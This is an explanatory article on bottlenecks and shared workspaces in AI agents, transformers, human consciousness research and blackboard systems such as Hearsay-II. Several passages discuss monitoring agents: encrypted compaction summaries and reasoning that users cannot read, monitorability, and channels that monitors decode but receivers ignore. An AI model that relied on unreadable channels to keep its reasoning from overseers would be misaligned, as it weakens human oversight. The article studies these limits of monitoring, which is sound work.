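# Limited-capacity bottlenecks and shared workspaces in AI agent architectures

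## What a bottleneck and a shared workspace are

A bottleneck is a point where a system can pass on much less information, or carry out far fewer dependent steps, than it can elsewhere. A shared workspace is a store of limited capacity that several processes write to and many can read. The best-known account of such a store is a theory of human consciousness, but similar arrangements exist in several kinds of AI system: blackboard programs, which post partial results to a common board; neural networks that exchange messages through a few slots; language models that write out their reasoning before they answer; and agents that work for hours with a memory of fixed size. If the information that guides an action has to pass through a bottleneck, that is a sensible place for overseers to monitor the system, provided they can read the content and the system really uses it.

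### A coding agent at work

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows this request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent's software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the permissions and the working folder, and the request itself. The language model reads the prompt and produces some reasoning and a tool call, here a shell command that prints the README. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, likewise defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop.

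This loop limits information at several points, starting with what the agent reads. A code repository may hold thousands of files, but the model sees only what a tool shows it. The agent in *SWE-agent* (2024) read files through a viewer that displayed a fixed number of lines at a time.

The context window also limits how much an agent can keep of what it has read. The window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can use in one call, including its own output. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model then continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently.

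An agent writes much less than it reads. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, measured a single agent fixing real software bugs with an open-weight model. An average task used about 2.8 million tokens, of which the model wrote 16,800, or about one in 170. That ratio overstates the difference because coding agents typically carry the whole conversation into every new round (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*), so the same text is counted many times. Excluding input that came from a cache of earlier text, the model read about 110,000 tokens per task and wrote roughly one token for every six or seven it read.

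Finally, an agent may hand part of the work to a sub-agent and get back only a condensed result. A sub-agent can go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary, which Anthropic says is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. The viewer in *SWE-Edit* (2026) receives an entire file and a query and returns a list of the relevant line ranges.

### A limit, a broadcast and a record

Bottlenecks, shared workspaces and inspectable scratchpads are easy to confuse. A bottleneck is only a limit on capacity. A shared workspace also has limited capacity, but it broadcasts what it holds to many processes at once. An inspectable scratchpad is a record that an outsider can read, and it need not have limited capacity or be shared.

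Compaction in Codex is a bottleneck without a broadcast or a readable record. In an early version, the model wrote its summary as an ordinary message, which the user could read and check. Bolin explains that the current version replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. The same model receives this list on its next call. The user can see that compaction has happened but cannot read the encrypted item.

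By contrast, a short session that never reaches compaction has a scratchpad but no bottleneck or shared workspace. The user can scroll through each command and its output, the software has discarded nothing, and only one model reads the history. Even so, the record the user sees may differ from what the model works with. Codex, for example, stores the model's reasoning in encrypted form, alongside a summary that the user can read.

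AFGW, a small language model that He and Wu (2026) built to study workspace theory in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, has a workspace but no scratchpad. In each of four rounds, its four modules each write a packet of numbers, the packets compete, and one weighted mixture of them goes to all the modules before their next read. The channel is limited and shared, but it contains no text, and the network resets it at every token.

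The definition of a workspace includes a capacity limit because a limit forces selection. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish uptake, the process that determines which information enters the workspace, from the broadcast that follows, and they attribute the need for selective attention during uptake to the workspace's limited storage. Broadcast is possible without a limit or selection. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers points out that a high-capacity AI system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without needing a special workspace.

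### Inside a transformer

The language models in these agents are transformers, and much of the argument about their bottlenecks depends on how a transformer moves information. The software cuts text into tokens, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

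A layer has two parts, attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head reads the streams at the current and earlier positions, weights them, and writes a mixture into the current position's stream. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token, which the software appends to the text before starting the next pass. The model generates a chain of thought, the text it writes as reasoning before its answer, in the same way, and later passes can attend to it as they can to the user's question.

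Elhage and colleagues class the residual stream among "bottleneck activations", which they expect to be unusually hard to interpret. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, they estimate, the layers below and the layers above each have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the stream has to connect them. They also saw hints that the sole function of some components is to clear space in the stream by deleting what other layers wrote.

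The residual stream also loosely resembles a workspace, since every layer reads from it and writes to it. But an attention head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily write to separate parts of the stream without changing each other's content, so contents don't all have to compete for a single place.

### Units of capacity

Capacity needs a unit, and the choice of unit can reverse the verdict on whether a channel is narrow.

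A channel's capacity in bits depends on how many distinct messages it can carry, so a channel with eight possible messages carries three bits. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language-model agents had to develop a shared code that needed eight distinct signals. The number of possible signals was the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length, |V|^L. Two tokens from a vocabulary of five give 25 signals (4.6 bits), and three tokens from a vocabulary of three give 27 (4.8 bits). Agents with three-token messages consistently did worse than agents with two-token messages at comparable capacity. When the channel offered exactly eight signals, agents that had accidentally given two objects the same name rarely repaired the mistake. One signal was left unused, but both agents had to discover it and agree which of the two objects it would name. Capacity in bits is therefore an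 upper limit, and how close a system comes to it depends on other factors.

Slots count separate items, whatever their size. Claude Code keeps five recent files, which take up five slots whether each is a few lines or many pages long. Tokens measure the size of context windows and summaries. Concepts are the natural unit for a store such as the J-space, a small set of internal representations inside Anthropic's model Claude. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the J-space as behaving like a limited workspace within a single forward pass. Serial steps count operations that each need the result of the one before. AFGW runs four rounds per token, and no module receives a packet written in the last round.

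A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 160,000 bits. A forward pass leaves behind more than the token, because later positions can also attend to the earlier streams. Written reasoning, however, allows more serial steps than a single forward pass. A forward pass ends at the top layer no matter how wide the stream is, while written reasoning can continue for as many passes as the context window allows. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step.

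A channel between agents can be split in the same way, narrow in tokens written but wide in tokens delivered. The Librarian of Cho and colleagues is a search sub-agent that may return only file locations and a short explanation. A tool then fetches the full code excerpts from those locations for the agent that asked. This works because both agents have access to the same repository. The Librarian was designed to save energy, since a model uses 30 to 1,000 times as much energy to write a token as to read one. It cut the energy use of two existing multi-agent systems by 11 to 30 percent without lowering the share of tasks they solved.

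### Ablation and transplant

An architecture diagram shows which channels a system has. Researchers study how a trained system uses a channel by interfering with that channel and observing the output.

Ablation means removing or zeroing a component to see what stops working. In AFGW, one module reads records of who holds each object, and another reads records of where each person is. The question "Where is the football?" needs both, because the network must find the holder and then the holder's location. With the workspace on, accuracy on these two-part questions was 98 percent. When He and Wu zeroed the broadcast, it fell by 69 to 78 points, while accuracy on questions that need only one set of records fell by at most 2.3 points, which shows that the network depends on the broadcast to combine facts.

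Ablating the channel does not show what the message contributes, because it breaks two different arrangements equally. The sender might pass on the holder's name for the receiver to look up in its own records, or it might already have the finished answer and send that for the receiver to repeat.

A transplant can show how the receiver uses the sender's message. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the general technique, in which an experimenter overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input and observes how the output changes. Suppose the receiver must say where the football is. In the current story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The experimenter copies the sender's message from the other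 story into the current run. A receiver that ignores the message will answer "room", and one that relays the other story's answer will say "kitchen". A receiver that takes the name Bill from the message and looks him up in its own records will answer "hospital". AFGW gave this third kind of answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases, or 97 percent, compared with 0.4 percent without a transplant.

The same researchers found that a model can have a broadcast channel that has almost no effect on its answers. They trained two models with a similar competitive broadcast but let one module read all the records. Both models answered every test question correctly. Zeroing everything the modules received from the broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and substituting the broadcast from another input changed none of the 2,048 outputs. The module with all the records had done the work alone, but someone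 who looked only at the architecture would have concluded that these models had a working workspace.

A small loss under ablation can also be misleading, because a model may use its workspace and still have another route to fall back on. Two models with a second route between the modules lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the workspace was zeroed. But both were using the workspace, since transplants through it changed 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of matching size.

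A version of this problem had already appeared in research on agents that learn to communicate. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling, where a message correlates with what the sender observes or intends, from positive listening, where the receiver changes its beliefs or behaviour because of the message. Agents can learn to signal without learning to listen. Decoding messages that the receiver ignores gives a monitor accurate information about the sender but none about what the receiver will do.

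Both methods can influence the results. Zeroing an activation can push a network into a state it never reaches in normal use, so researchers also substitute an average value or one from another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of substitute and of score can change which parts of a model appear to matter. AFGW is also easy to study because it has 6.9 million parameters and no route between modules except the workspace. When He and Wu tried a transplant on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer, the combined answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128 (about 55 percent), a clear effect but far below 97 percent.

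### Four questions for any channel

Brains, blackboard systems and language-model agents have little hardware in common, but the same questions apply to a narrow channel in each. Compaction is a quick example of how to answer them.

- What limits the channel? For compaction it is the context window, in tokens. Elsewhere the limit may come from a designer's choice of slots, from the number of layers or from biology.
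- What gets in? Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and drop redundant tool output. A detail whose importance appears only later may already be gone.
- Who uses the contents? The model does, on its next call, though the presence of a line in the summary is no proof that the line affects what the model does. That takes an intervention such as a transplant.
- What can an overseer learn by reading it? A plain-text summary offers a good deal and an encrypted one almost nothing. Researchers treat this as a matter of degree under the name monitorability, meaning how accurately a monitor (a person or a model that reads an agent's reasoning, memory or actions) can predict a stated property of the agent's behaviour from what it reads.

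## The workspace theory of the human brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988) that the human mind has a shared workspace and that people are conscious of whatever it currently holds. On this view, most mental work happens without awareness, carried out in parallel by specialised processors that recognise faces, read words and keep the body balanced. According to lecture slides by Dehaene (2026), a neuroscientist who has developed the theory since the 1990s, only one coalition of processors at a time sends its outputs to the workspace in Baars's model. The workspace has limited capacity and broadcasts what it receives to all the other processors.

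In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) use "conscious" in the narrow sense of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for report, memory and action. They set aside phenomenal consciousness, which is pure experience without further processing, and note that researchers still argue about how much the distinction matters. So one can accept that the workspace explains how the brain shares information without accepting that it explains experience.

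### Processors and workspace neurons

In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) proposed a brain-based version of Baars's psychological theory, with two computational spaces. One consists of modular processors for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention. The other is a single workspace of heavily interconnected neurons with long-range axons, the fibres that carry signals to distant areas. These neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

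Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, explain that the workspace has no fixed borders, since circuits join and leave it from moment to moment. When a processor joins, its content becomes available to the other processors in its original format, without a second copy. Dehaene and Naccache also reject the picture of a central screen on which the brain displays its results.

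Some information can never enter the workspace, because neurons must represent it by actively firing and must have two-way connections with the workspace. For example, people can hear where a sound comes from, but they have no access to the tiny difference in its arrival time between the two ears, because the brain encodes that difference in the lengths of its connections. Among the candidates that qualify, attention amplifies one while active workspace neurons inhibit the rest. Nothing supervises this competition, which Dehaene and Naccache describe as random fluctuation in the workspace, constrained by the person's goals, rewards and situation.

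The workspace adds flexibility, as an experiment by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz (1995) illustrates. Participants had to say whether a string of characters was green or red, and just before each string the word GREEN or RED appeared. People normally respond faster when the word matches the colour. Here the word was wrong 75 percent of the time, so a participant who noticed the pattern could prepare for the opposite colour. Participants who could see the word did so and became faster on the mismatched trials. In other trials, the experimenters masked the word by showing other shapes so close to it in time that nobody consciously saw it. Participants still automatically responded faster when the masked word matched the colour, but they could not use it to prepare for the opposite colour.

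### From a faint spot to a report

Van Vugt and colleagues (2018) tracked the signal from a single stimulus through monkeys' brains. Mashour and colleagues treat the study as a direct test of the theory. The monkeys looked towards a faint spot on a screen if they saw it and towards a fixed location if they did not, while electrodes recorded from two visual areas, V1 and V4, and from the prefrontal cortex.

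The spot first excites neurons in V1, where visual signals enter the cortex. The signal then travels through V4 towards the front of the brain, mostly across fast synapses, and can fail at any stage. Very weak signals tended to disappear between V1 and V4, while stronger ones reached V4 but faded before they had much effect on the prefrontal cortex.

If enough activity reaches the prefrontal cortex, higher areas send signals back through slower synapses to the areas that excited them. These signals strengthen the original activity, which excites the higher areas further. Workspace researchers call this sudden, self-amplifying spread "ignition". Human recordings show activity on seen and unseen trials diverging 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. Before then, the response can be the same whether or not the person goes on to see anything. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in their commentary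 *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, put the divergence at about 250 milliseconds and add that a stimulus right at the threshold can split trials into two groups, as if the brain tips one way or the other.

Recurrent activity between frontal and other areas then sustains the content after the stimulus has gone. This gives the motor system time to use the content, and the monkey moves its eyes to where the spot was. On some trials the prefrontal cortex ignited with no spot on the screen, and the monkeys still reported one, so their reports followed the state of the workspace even when it didn't match the stimulus.

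Recordings from inside the human skull fit the same sequence. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, patients with implanted electrodes viewed masked and unmasked words. Of the 19 frontal electrodes, 18 responded to the unmasked words, which patients could see, but barely responded to the masked ones. In the other lobes, unmasked words affected only 50 to 76 percent of active sites. However, the frontal electrodes came from only a few patients.

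Most of this evidence is correlational, so ignition could be a consequence of seeing something rather than its mechanism. Manita and colleagues (2015) came closer to showing a cause in an experiment on mice. They used light to silence the feedback from a higher motor area to the cortex that handles touch. The early response to a touch remained, but the late amplification shrank and the mice failed to perceive the touch.

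Ignition is also hard to separate from the preparation of a response. One usual marker of ignition is the P3b, a late electrical wave measured on the scalp. The P3b disappears when a stimulus is irrelevant to the task, even if people say they saw it, while an earlier wave that peaks at about 260 milliseconds remains. Mashour and colleagues consider the matter unresolved because such a stimulus might have been visible without anyone attending to it at the time.

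### How narrow the limit is

Psychologists measured the limited capacity of conscious processing long before anyone recorded ignition. Suppose a person must press one key for a high or low tone and another for a letter that appears afterwards. If the tone and letter are far apart in time, both responses are fast. As the gap shrinks, the response to the letter slows down, and at the shortest gaps each millisecond taken from the gap adds about a millisecond to the response time, as expected if the second decision has to wait for the first to finish. This delay, called the psychological refractory period, affects perception as well as the response. Mashour and colleagues report that a second task can postpone conscious access by much more than 300 milliseconds.

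In other cases, people miss the second item entirely. Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell (1992) showed people a stream of about ten letters a second and asked them to name the one white letter and say whether an X came after it. People often missed an X that appeared between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the white letter, an effect called the attentional blink. They had little trouble with the same X when told to ignore the white letter, so their eyes could pick it up.

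Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something because attention is elsewhere, and it can occur without a rapid stream of stimuli. Mack and Rock (1998) gave people a demanding visual task and, on one trial, showed them something unexpected. As Dehaene and Naccache recount, many participants denied that anything had appeared, and in some conditions they missed even a large black circle shown for 700 milliseconds at the centre of their vision. When the unexpected item was a word, people who hadn't noticed it were still more likely to use it when they later completed a word from its first letters, so their brains had identified the word even though they couldn't report it. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris (1999), about half of the people who were counting basketball passes in a video missed someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

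These experiments suggest a limit of about one item at a time, whereas estimates of working memory, the short-term store that people use while thinking, are higher. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put its capacity at about four chunks. A chunk is anything a person already treats as a unit, so the letters F, B and I can take up one place instead of three. In a typical experiment, people see N coloured squares, then a blank, then the squares again with one colour possibly changed. If a person remembers K of the squares and guesses about the others, Cowan's formula recovers K from the results:

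K = N × (hit rate + correct-rejection rate − 1)

The hit rate is the share of changes the person detects, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of unchanged displays they identify as unchanged. With eight squares and 75 percent on both measures, K is 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1), or four. Someone who guesses throughout gets 50 percent on both and a K of zero.

The limits of one and four are compatible if they apply to different things. The refractory period reflects a limit on how many decisions a person can make at once, and Cowan's number is a limit on how much a person can hold ready for use. The 2026 commentary by Dehaene and Naccache describes both limits, with a workspace limited to one attended representation at a time and a working memory of typically three or four slots. A chunk can be a single colour or a familiar phrase, so four chunks do not equal a fixed number of bits.

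In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. This figure measures how quickly people can make choices that an observer could not have predicted. For example, a fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. They contrast this with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in.

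Ten bits per second is a rate, so it doesn't measure how much the workspace holds at any moment, and it depends on what counts as behaviour. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) dispute the figure in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* because it leaves out the continuous control of the body. A typist, for example, also has to sit upright and adjust every finger movement, which a count of keystrokes doesn't capture. Workspace theory assigns most of this control to unconscious processors, so the objection weakens the figure more as a limit on the whole brain than as a rough limit on deliberate choice.

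### The Cogitate experiment

Studies of each theory of consciousness have tended to come from its own supporters. To avoid this, a consortium called Cogitate brought together advocates of workspace theory and of integrated information theory, according to which consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself and is located mainly in the posterior cortex, at the back of the brain. Both sides approved the predictions and the criteria for failure in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results.

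Of the experiment's 256 participants, 120 lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow; 102 underwent magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity; and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes already inside their skulls. Everyone saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, in three orientations, and watched for a few rare targets. The images unrelated to the current target were the most informative, because people saw them without having to respond.

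| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | The prefrontal cortex carries it | The posterior cortex carries it best, and prefrontal signals add nothing | Both areas carried the category; only the posterior cortex reliably carried orientation; prefrontal signals added nothing |
| How does it last? | Prefrontal ignition when the image appears and when it disappears, with silent storage in between | Posterior activity lasts as long as the image | No prefrontal ignition at the end; lasting posterior activity for category but not for orientation |
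| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and the face or object areas, briefly | Early and higher visual areas, throughout | The registered measure supported neither theory |

The strongest evidence against workspace theory was the absence of ignition when the image ended. The content of experience changed when a blank screen replaced the image, so the workspace should have updated. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted responses at both the start and end of the image. Ferrante and colleagues doubt that their methods were too weak to detect this pattern, because the same analysis found it at ten electrodes in visual areas.

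Prefrontal activity also carried surprisingly little detail. Using signals from the implanted electrodes, a decoder could distinguish faces from objects with about 70 percent accuracy in the prefrontal cortex, for a few tenths of a second, compared with more than 95 percent in the posterior cortex. Decoders could not identify which particular face or object a person was looking at from prefrontal activity. Perhaps the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only categories and other abstract content, which would be a much smaller role than workspace theory gave it. The theory can accommodate the finding that prefrontal signals added no information, because it holds that the prefrontal cortex distributes information it receives from elsewhere.

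Integrated information theory met its registered criteria on the second question but failed on the third, because the synchrony it predicted within the posterior cortex did not last. Workspace theory did better on an exploratory measure of connectivity, based on whether signals in two areas grow and shrink together. By this measure, the prefrontal cortex linked up with face and object areas within the predicted time. But the researchers turned to this measure after the registered one had supported neither theory, so the result is weaker evidence.

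Workspace theorists have replied that the test for ignition at the end of the image was unfair. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), including Naccache, write that the theory predicts a second ignition only if the person is aware of the image ending. They also point out that Cogitate never compared seen with unseen images, so it could not isolate the activity specific to consciousness. Both points are reasonable, since nothing in the task required people to notice when an image disappeared. Still, the theory's proponents had approved the original prediction before they saw the data, and the revised version is harder to disprove. The account of storage has also changed. Cogitate registered a prediction of a silent state between two ignitions, while the 2026 protocol predicts active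 maintenance for as long as the person remains conscious of the content.

The protocol describes an experiment that would interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in macaques and light to silence it in mice. If the prefrontal cortex matters in the way workspace theory claims, this interference should change what a decoder can read from the parietal cortex, further back in the brain.

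Other studies find a similar weakness in the theory's anatomy. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human skull, frontal areas mostly respond briefly when a stimulus appears, perhaps to select content that posterior areas hold. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* reports that frontal and parietal areas also represent unseen content, and that the code is similar enough to the one for seen content for a decoder to transfer between them. Workspace theory allows unseen stimuli to leave a weak, fading trace in these areas, but it has more trouble explaining the shared code. None of these results rules out a limited channel with a broadcast somewhere in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested proposed locations and timings, which a theorist could revise while keeping the computational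 core.

### What people can and cannot report

Researchers cannot directly observe what someone is conscious of, so they rely on what the person reports. Dehaene and Naccache treat these reports as primary data that a theory has to explain. On their account, the workspace connects to the language and motor systems, so a person can describe anything it contains. If someone repeatedly denies seeing a word, researchers conclude that the word did not enter the workspace.

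The brain can process a stimulus that a person denies seeing. In one experiment, people judged whether numbers were larger or smaller than five and pressed a key with the corresponding hand. A masked number shown beforehand activated the motor cortex for the matching hand, though nobody saw the number. Similarly, when an illusion makes an object look smaller than it is, people who reach for it quickly still open their fingers to nearly the right width. If they have to wait before reaching, the illusion begins to affect their grip. Dehaene and Naccache infer that an accurate estimate of the object's size guides the hand without reaching consciousness and fades within moments.

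Reports can also contain false explanations. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres, and in most of these patients only the left hemisphere can speak. In one test, Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not received the image of the snow, and it made up a reason that fitted the information it had, a process psychologists call confabulation.

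People with intact brains can also invent reasons for their behavior. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they defended a choice they had never made, an effect called choice blindness. They sometimes cited features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none.

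The man described the earrings in front of him correctly but was wrong about why he had made his choice. People can therefore report accurately what is in the workspace and still misdescribe the process that led to a decision. Dehaene and Naccache expect people to report their own methods reliably only when the work is slow, deliberate and step by step, because the intermediate results then pass through the workspace. Someone multiplying 32 by 47 in their head can list the main steps, such as multiplying 2 by 7 and then 3 by 7, but cannot say how they know that 2 times 7 is 14.

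## Blackboards, from Hearsay-II to teams of language-model agents

Baars's theory of the brain's workspace drew on blackboard systems, which programmers had already built. In a blackboard system, independent programs read partial results from a shared board and add their own for the others to use. The classic example is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University developed in the 1970s with DARPA funding.

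Hearsay-II had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, enough for spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Its predecessor, Hearsay-I, had fewer than 100, according to a tutorial by Erman and Lesser, *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*. Speech is hard to understand because there is uncertainty at every stage, as Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980). A listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" has four versions of a three-word phrase to consider.

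### How Hearsay-II worked

The board had seven levels, from measurements of the sound at the bottom to a database query at the top. Most of the work took place on the five levels in between.

| Level | What a hypothesis there claims |
|---|---|
| Segment | This stretch of sound is probably one of these speech sounds |
| Syllable | These segments form a syllable of this type |
| Word | The speaker said "Feldman" here |
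| Word sequence | "And" and "Feldman" come one after the other |
| Phrase | "And Feldman" is a possible part of a sentence |

Each hypothesis had a start and end time within the recording, a credibility rating from 0 to 100, and links to the hypotheses from which it had been inferred.

Hearsay-II had thirteen programs, called knowledge sources, each with a condition that described when it could contribute and an action that usually added or changed hypotheses. The source that proposed words, for example, responded to new syllables. A monitor tracked changes to the board and placed the affected sources in a queue, so the sources did not have to call or refer to one another.

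Before each step, a scheduler calculated a priority for every action in the queue and ran the one with the highest. The priority depended on the hypotheses that had triggered the action and a short description of the changes it would probably make. It also depended on the best hypotheses so far in each part of the recording, which the scheduler marked down if they did not soon become part of a larger hypothesis.

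### A question in 39 steps

Erman and colleagues trace one 2.25-second question through the system: "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The first sources divided the sound into segments, grouped the segments into syllable types and looked up words that contained those syllables. This put 90 words on the board, of which four were correct ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"). "Any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing.

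Ratings of single words were unreliable, so another source looked for neighbouring words that fitted together in time and that the grammar allowed in that order. It posted four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).

The system then tried to extend these fragments. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and comparing them with the sound eliminated 277. The highest-rated remaining word, "Reddy", was wrong. It scored 85, while the correct word, "any", scored only 65. If the scheduler had always followed the highest rating, it would have continued with "are Reddy". But it was designed to also try phrases that looked almost as good, so it turned to "and Feldman". Of the 100 words that could come before that phrase, "Feigenbaum" matched best. Its rating of 80 was lower than that of "Reddy",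 but the scheduler also took length into account, and "Feigenbaum" covered much more of the recording.

Working backwards, the system added "by" and then "any". An earlier fragment, "are any", ended with the same word, so the source that joined phrases merged the two fragments into a complete sentence. Another source then discarded several dozen competitors that were unlikely to beat it. The search continued through candidates such as "are Reddy cited by", found nothing better and stopped. A final source turned the sentence into a query for the database.

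In a test at the end of 1976, one speaker gave Hearsay-II 23 new sentences. It produced the wrong query for 9 percent of them and got at least one word wrong in 19 percent. DARPA had asked for less than 10 percent error in meaning, but with many speakers rather than one.

### A shortage of attention

Hearsay-II's board had no fixed number of slots, but processing time was scarce because each new hypothesis could trigger several sources, whose results could trigger still more. Erman and colleagues call the scheduler's job selective attention. In the example, the scheduler never tried to extend "Shaw and Marvin", although the phrase stayed on the board for many steps. Limiting what went onto the board was also meant to save processing time. The source that proposed words posted only some of its candidates and kept the rest in its own store, in case the search stalled.

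Two experiments show how much the choice of the next step mattered. The system got 48 percent of test sentences wrong when it ran every triggered source in rounds, compared with 29 percent when the scheduler set priorities. It also needed less than half the processing time with the scheduler. In the other experiment, the error rate was 33 percent when the system started from promising fragments anywhere in the sentence and 53 percent when it worked from left to right. These tests used different versions of the system and different sentences, so their error rates aren't comparable with the final 19 percent.

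Selection helped only when the ratings were good enough to guide it. An earlier version also let the scheduler move freely among segments, syllables and single words, which did more harm than good. The first word hypotheses included only about 75 percent of the words spoken, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among about 20 rivals for the same stretch of sound. The designers went back to processing the lower levels in a fixed order and let the scheduler choose among longer fragments.

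HARPY, another Carnegie-Mellon system, had no blackboard and did even better. It combined the pronunciations, vocabulary and grammar into one network of 15,000 nodes and searched it for the path that best matched the sound. On the same test data, it made errors in meaning on 5 percent of sentences, compared with 9 percent for Hearsay-II, and used less computation. Erman and colleagues attribute this partly to more debugging and better rules for how words run together. HARPY's efficiency also let it keep weak candidates for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. Erman and colleagues expected the blackboard to be more useful for tasks whose knowledge was too varied to fit into a single network.

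The blackboard made the system easier to inspect because a reader could follow the links from the final sentence down to the sounds that supported it. But to learn why the system had neglected a phrase, the reader also needed the scheduler's priorities, which were stored elsewhere. Some rejected words never reached the blackboard.

Psychologists and computer scientists have also built narrow limits into programs because they think minds have such limits. In ACT-R, a theory of human thought that runs as a computer program, each buffer holds one chunk and only one rule can fire at a time. Soar can apply many rules in parallel but selects one operator, its unit of deliberate action, at a time. LIDA follows Baars's theory, including its competition for a single broadcast. Hearsay-II could have run more knowledge sources on a faster computer without changing the idea behind it, but letting ACT-R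 fire two rules at once would change its predictions about people, such as how long they take to do two tasks together.

### Boards and planners for language models

Hearsay-II's designers and their rivals disagreed about whether programs should select their own tasks or a central controller should assign them. A team at the Stanford Research Institute chose central control because it thought programs that communicate only indirectly miss opportunities to guide each other. Erman and colleagues preferred the blackboard because a program could use a result without having to identify the program that produced it, which made programs easy to add or replace.

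The same choice arises in teams of language-model agents. A central planner has to know what each agent can do before it can assign the work. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), the agents volunteer instead. A main agent posts a request on a board, and agents responsible for different parts of a large data collection decide whether they can help. On three benchmarks, this design's success rate was 13 to 57 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative tested. The alternatives included a team with a controller that assigned the tasks. The main agent still decided what to ask for, so the comparison is mostly evidence about how to distribute work and provides little evidence about teams with no one in charge.

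Competition can also replace some of a planner's decisions within a single agent. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026), simple monitors check each request in parallel and assign priorities to their signals. The software that runs the agent receives the signal with the highest priority. If a customer asks for a $15,000 refund, the risk monitor's priority of 0.95 exceeds the 0.90 of the monitor that recognises refund requests, so the software escalates the case instead of paying. If the payment service is down, the signal reporting the outage has the highest priority, at 0.99, and the software looks for the cheapest route through the remaining tools.

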